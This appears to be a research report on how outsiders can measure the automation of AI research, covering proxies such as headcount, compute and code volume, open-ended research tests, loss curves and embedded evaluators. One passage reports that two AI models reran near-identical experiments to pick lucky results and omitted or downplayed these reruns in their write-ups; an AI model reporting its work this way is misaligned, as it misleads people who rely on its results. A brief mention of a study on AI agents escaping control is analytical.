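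Synthetic data was clearly better value on a small budget, but the comparison may overstate its advantage. Language models both labelled the synthetic pairs and judged the final answers, so they may have favoured the same things in ways that people wouldn't. The judge agreed with two human raters 66–78% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. The price of $1.30 is also for ordinary crowd work, and would buy only 55 seconds of a specialist's time at the $85 an hour that Mercor pays.

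### Tests of open-ended research

Architecture searches and speedruns give an agent a score to improve. Much research starts without such a score, and agents have done worse when they had to come up with the idea themselves.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a post-training technique. Epoch AI compared their methods with SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the SDPO paper, and each got 3,000 GPU-hours. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and counting only the changes the task allowed, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

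Both models also repeated nearly identical runs and kept the best results, which can make a useless method look good by luck. In its notes, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it barely mentioned its reruns in its write-up. Sol left its own reruns out of its write-up.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. These models already had the idea, so at least part of the difficulty was in implementing it.

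*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credit for GPUs. It reviewed the literature, fixed faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a paper, with very little help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

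The agent's initial ideas were close to those of the human researchers, but it dropped them after small, weak experiments. On one question it had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later raised, and the agent mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs used less than half of the model budget. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

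The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Anonymous peer review avoids this problem, and AI-written papers have passed it, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances.

Agents sometimes succeed on research problems. In *ResearchGym* (2026), an agent using GPT-5 improved on the starting method in only 1 of 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the human solution. More recent models are not yet reliable either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found in November that none of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees when given real tasks from the organization's work.

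AI companies describe much more automation in their own research. GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a loosely specified prompt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Anthropic said in June 2026 that people make fewer than 10% of the decisions about research direction. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

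These accounts may be consistent with the poor results in open-ended tests, because post-training a model to do well on known benchmarks is more like a speedrun than like writing an original paper. How much agents can speed up AI development depends on how much of that work consists of improving a known score, and Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know that proportion.

*Better Call Sol The Workhorse*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI cautioned that such figures on its researchers' use of AI do not measure research progress on their own. Without a starting level, readers also cannot tell whether the share grew from 0.01% to 1%, for example, or from 0.5% to 50%.

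## How automation changes what outsiders can infer

Outsiders can estimate effort from a proxy only if the ratio between the two stays fairly stable. Cottier and colleagues, for example, had to assume what share of their time contributors spent on GPT-4 to convert its contributor list into researcher-years. Now that AI agents do some of the research, such a list may still give a fair estimate of human labour, but it leaves out the agents' work.

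| Proxy | Ratio it assumes | Effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | hours of work per listed person | still usable for human labour, too low for all work |
| Headcount | research done per employee | rises by an unknown amount |
| Payroll | pay per unit of research | falls, because agents' work appears under compute |
| Lines of code | hours per thousand lines | can fall a hundredfold or more |
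| Annotators | examples per hour of human labelling | breaks down where models write or label the examples |
| Compute | experiments per unit of computing | the total still means the same, but agents now use part of it |

### Headcount, payroll and compute

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Self-reports like this are weak evidence. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

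The amount of code is easier to measure but also hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. His estimate depends on how much coding matters to research. If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code and everything else stays the same, eight times the code doubles that output (8^(1/3) = 2). With a sixth root, the gain is only 41%.

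Payroll excludes spending on coding agents, which may already exceed researchers' pay. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of coding agents at $2,400 a day in October 2026, up 62% in a month, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Over 230 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $552,000, while Cottier and colleagues assumed median annual pay of $330,000. OpenAI valued the usage at list prices, so the computing probably cost it less. Companies would normally record this spending as compute, so labour's share of costs would appear to shrink even if people and agents together did far more research.

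The number of annotators is also a weak guide to how much preference data a developer has. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that synthetic preference pairs cost about a hundredth as much as human ones, so a developer can greatly expand its data without hiring more annotators.

Compute is the most robust of the six proxies, because a FLOP is the same whether a person or an agent requested it. But the ratio of total to final-run compute may rise or fall. Suppose a project spends $1 million on its final run and $3 million on experiments, a ratio of 4. If running agents adds $2 million of compute and the experiments stay the same, the ratio rises to 6. If the agents choose experiments well enough to cut that spending to $500,000, the ratio falls to 3.5, even with the agents' $2 million included. The range of 2 to 6 for language-model projects comes mostly from teams that did their research without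 agents.

### Lines of code: the Bun port

Software engineers have long estimated labour from the length of a program. In 1981 Barry Boehm published COCOMO, a set of formulas fitted to past projects. The basic version for small teams doing familiar work is:

person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, had about 535,000 lines of code in the programming language Zig. The formula gives an estimate of about 1,758 person-months of work, or 146 person-years. Yet *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner ported it to the language Rust in 11 days by supervising a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

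Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude later worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. One copy wrote each piece of code, and at least two others checked it for bugs. An early attempt failed within minutes because the copies overwrote one another's work, so Sumner had Claude change the instructions. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

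Eleven days is about a twentieth of a working year, so the formula overestimates the human labour in the port by a factor of almost 3,000. Automation accounts for only part of this. Sumner thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a full year to do the port by hand. If the team had five people, the formula's estimate would be 29 times too high even for the manual port, and Claude would have reduced the labour by a further factor of about 100. The estimate for a human team is only Sumner's judgement, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

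A port is also unusually well suited to agents. The old code specified what the new code should do, and Bun already had a test suite with a million assertions (individual checks) that worked with either language. The 11 days don't include the years people spent writing that code and those tests. Someone searching for a better model architecture has no finished version to translate, so a hundredfold saving on a port is a poor guide to the saving on research.

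### The same progress from different inputs

Even exact figures for staff and compute wouldn't show how much of a company's progress came from AI. A simple production function with two inputs, research labour and compute, illustrates the problem. In terms of growth:

growth in progress = (growth in staff × AI uplift)^a × (growth in compute)^(1 − a)

AI uplift is how many times as much work each person gets done with AI as without it, and *a* is the weight of labour. Suppose progress becomes twice as fast while staff double and compute grows by 50%. The AI uplift must then be 1.96 if *a* is 0.3, 1.33 if *a* is 0.5, and 1.13 if *a* is 0.7. All three pairs of values fit the observations equally well. An outsider who doesn't know the growth in staff or compute can fit many more combinations.

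In separate survey questions, OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's compute and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers, 30% of compute and 40% of headcount, offer a hint about *a*. If the two losses would do equal damage, then 0.6^a = 0.7^(1 − a), so *a* ≈ 0.41 and the uplift in the example above is 1.51.

The second answer also implies an uplift. If losing the agents is as bad as losing 40% of the staff, the agents multiply the team's labour by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. A team that was 12 times as productive with AI should be willing to give up 92% of its staff to keep the AI. The two surveys covered different companies and both asked about hypothetical situations, but the gap between their results is a good reason to distrust either number.

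The formula also assumes a fixed elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If σ is low, adding AI researchers soon stops helping because they have to wait for chips to run their experiments, while if it is high, good judgement about which experiments to run can make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effects on the economy, lets users choose how strongly AI and human inputs complement each other.

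One way to estimate σ is to see how companies respond to prices:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

K is research compute, L is research staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 0.5 only 1.4 times as much.

An attempt to do this for AI companies used the released models in Epoch AI's database to estimate each company's compute. For OpenAI in 2023 and 2024, this gave about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP of research compute, excluding the training of released models, worth about $30 million. But OpenAI spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, so the estimate was more than 30 times too low. Compared with the $4.5 billion of exploratory compute implied by Denain and Wu's estimate, it was about 150 times too low.

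A constant proportional error in K does not affect the estimate of σ, because multiplying every K by 30 only adds ln 30 to the intercept. An error that changes with w/r does bias the estimate. Suppose relative wages double and true compute per researcher also doubles, so σ is 1. If released models' share of compute halves over the same period, measured compute per researcher stays flat and the estimate of σ is 0. The share does vary, since the ratio of R&D compute to final runs in the company accounts ranges from 4.4 to 10.4. Agents also make it unclear whether to count chips in K or L, because the same chips can run either an experiment or an AI researcher.

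The estimate of returns to testing in chess avoids some of this, because a Fishtest test is the same whether a person or an agent wrote the patch.

Controlled experiments can separate some causes of progress by changing one input at a time. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes small models trained with different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed to reach a given benchmark performance 12-fold, and better model designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less in large models, and that the main benefit of new designs was to make much larger training runs possible.

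Outsiders can't repeat this experiment on a closed model without its earlier designs and datasets. Even if they could, finding that better data caused a gain wouldn't show whether people or automated researchers improved the data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could find by testing.

### The faster fall in pretraining loss

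In November 2026, OpenAI published its pre-training losses, which gave outsiders a new measure of output. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

In the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before, so the line should flatten if compute grows steadily. The line did not flatten, so something must have changed if the measurements are sound. OpenAI may have increased compute faster, found better methods or improved its data, and the line would look the same in each case.

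Part of the contrast comes from averaging over an uneven period. OpenAI puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The two models came out at most 15 months apart, so the loss fell by at least 0.06 a year between them, about three times the average for the slow period. The loss then stayed near 0.90 through GPT-4o, o1 and o3, while OpenAI made large gains in post-training. Some of the acceleration in 2026 may therefore reflect a return to larger pre-training runs, which would match SemiAnalysis' description of GPT-5.5 as the first scale-up since GPT-4.5.

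The measurements could also exaggerate the change. The test data come from OpenAI's own code, so training on more code, or on code of a similar style, could lower the loss without improving the model as much in general. thezvi reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

OpenAI attributes only the smaller part of the acceleration to automation, although it says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI has seen the internal records, so its explanation is better evidence of the cause than the slope of the curve. The acceleration is therefore good evidence that pre-training improved quickly, but weak evidence that AI agents were the reason.

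Loss also doesn't measure most of what happens after pre-training, as Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published Anthropic's loss curve. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the post, gives the comparison, in which capability means the score on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

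| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An outsider who tracked only loss would have missed almost all the progress from GPT-4o to o3 and ranked GPT-4.5 above o3.

### Logs and metrics

Automation can also leave better records. People seldom write down every idea that failed, but agents' work usually produces a log of commands, code changes and results. The Bun port left 6,502 commits (saved changes to the code). In *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, kiriz used this public history to reconstruct the order of the work, including how often agents repeated each stage and three successive methods of checking that the code compiled. An outsider could not have learned this from the finished program. However, the number of commits is not the number of design iterations, since one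 commit may fix a typing error and another may replace a whole component.

METR's work on the nanoGPT speedrun shows how much harder human effort is to measure. To estimate it, METR interviewed two leading contributors and asked a language model to judge the work behind each improvement, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours per 1% speedup, and the contributors said that most of their time had gone into ideas that didn't work. The contest's total speedup was 33-fold, equivalent to about 351 steps of 1%:

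ln 33 / ln 1.01 ≈ 351, and 351 × 16 hours ≈ 5,600 hours

That is about 2.8 researcher-years at 2,000 hours a year, if each step took the same amount of work. METR calls its 16-hour figure very uncertain. For the agents it tested, by contrast, METR could add up the cost of running the models and their experiments.

METR used these figures to calculate an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is the cheaper choice. The six models tested had horizons between $0 and $3,300, while a 1% improvement by a person cost about $2,500. Newer models would probably do better. If outsiders knew the horizons for many kinds of research, they could judge which work a company was likely to give to agents.

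OpenAI has begun to publish other measures of automation. It estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. At the October rate, agents that attempted 1,000 three-hour tasks would replace about 1,380 hours of human work. To make this calculation for the whole company, outsiders would need to know how many tasks agents attempt. The success rate also varies by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models.

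OpenAI also records how many weeks its researchers spend on different areas. It reports that documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. If it published the totals for every area, outsiders could replace some of their guesses about headcount with records of human labour.

Comparing losses between companies also requires a common unit, because their tokenizers differ. thezvi quotes Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman as suggesting bits per byte:

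bits per byte = loss per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

A model with a loss of 0.80 and 4 bytes per token has a loss of 0.289 bits per byte, while a model with a loss of 0.90 and 4.6 bytes per token has 0.282. The second model predicts the text better, although its loss per token is higher. Companies would still have to test their models on the same text.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In a July note on expenditure horizons, METR (2026) pointed out that crediting progress to AI also requires estimates of what human research and training compute contributed. Few outsiders can get the data needed for these estimates. METR got much of it at Anthropic between August and October 2026, when the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

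thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw. It includes headcount, the credit that individual staff received for progress, training compute, lines of code, spending on agents and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

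The main public evidence is the AECI score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The unreleased models also affected the result, and thezvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

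Access to internal data helped most in investigating what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that it was not caused by faster growth in training compute. Outsiders can't rule out that explanation for OpenAI's loss curve. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Even with the internal data, it found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

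The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

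Redactions were much less of a problem in METR's earlier study of whether AI agents could escape control at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Companies probably have more reason to hide how they make progress than how they supervise their agents, which makes research effort harder to reconstruct.

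Even a heavily redacted assessment can correct a company's public account. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was a speedup of just below two times, that the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

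The assessment also revealed unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three whose training runs finished between July and October 2026, and another from 2022. Anthropic may have since released some of the recent ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have now made longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, describes agreements with METR and three other groups that let OpenAI redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. An evaluator might therefore learn how many designs a company tried and dropped, and how good the second-best one was, but be unable to publish either figure.
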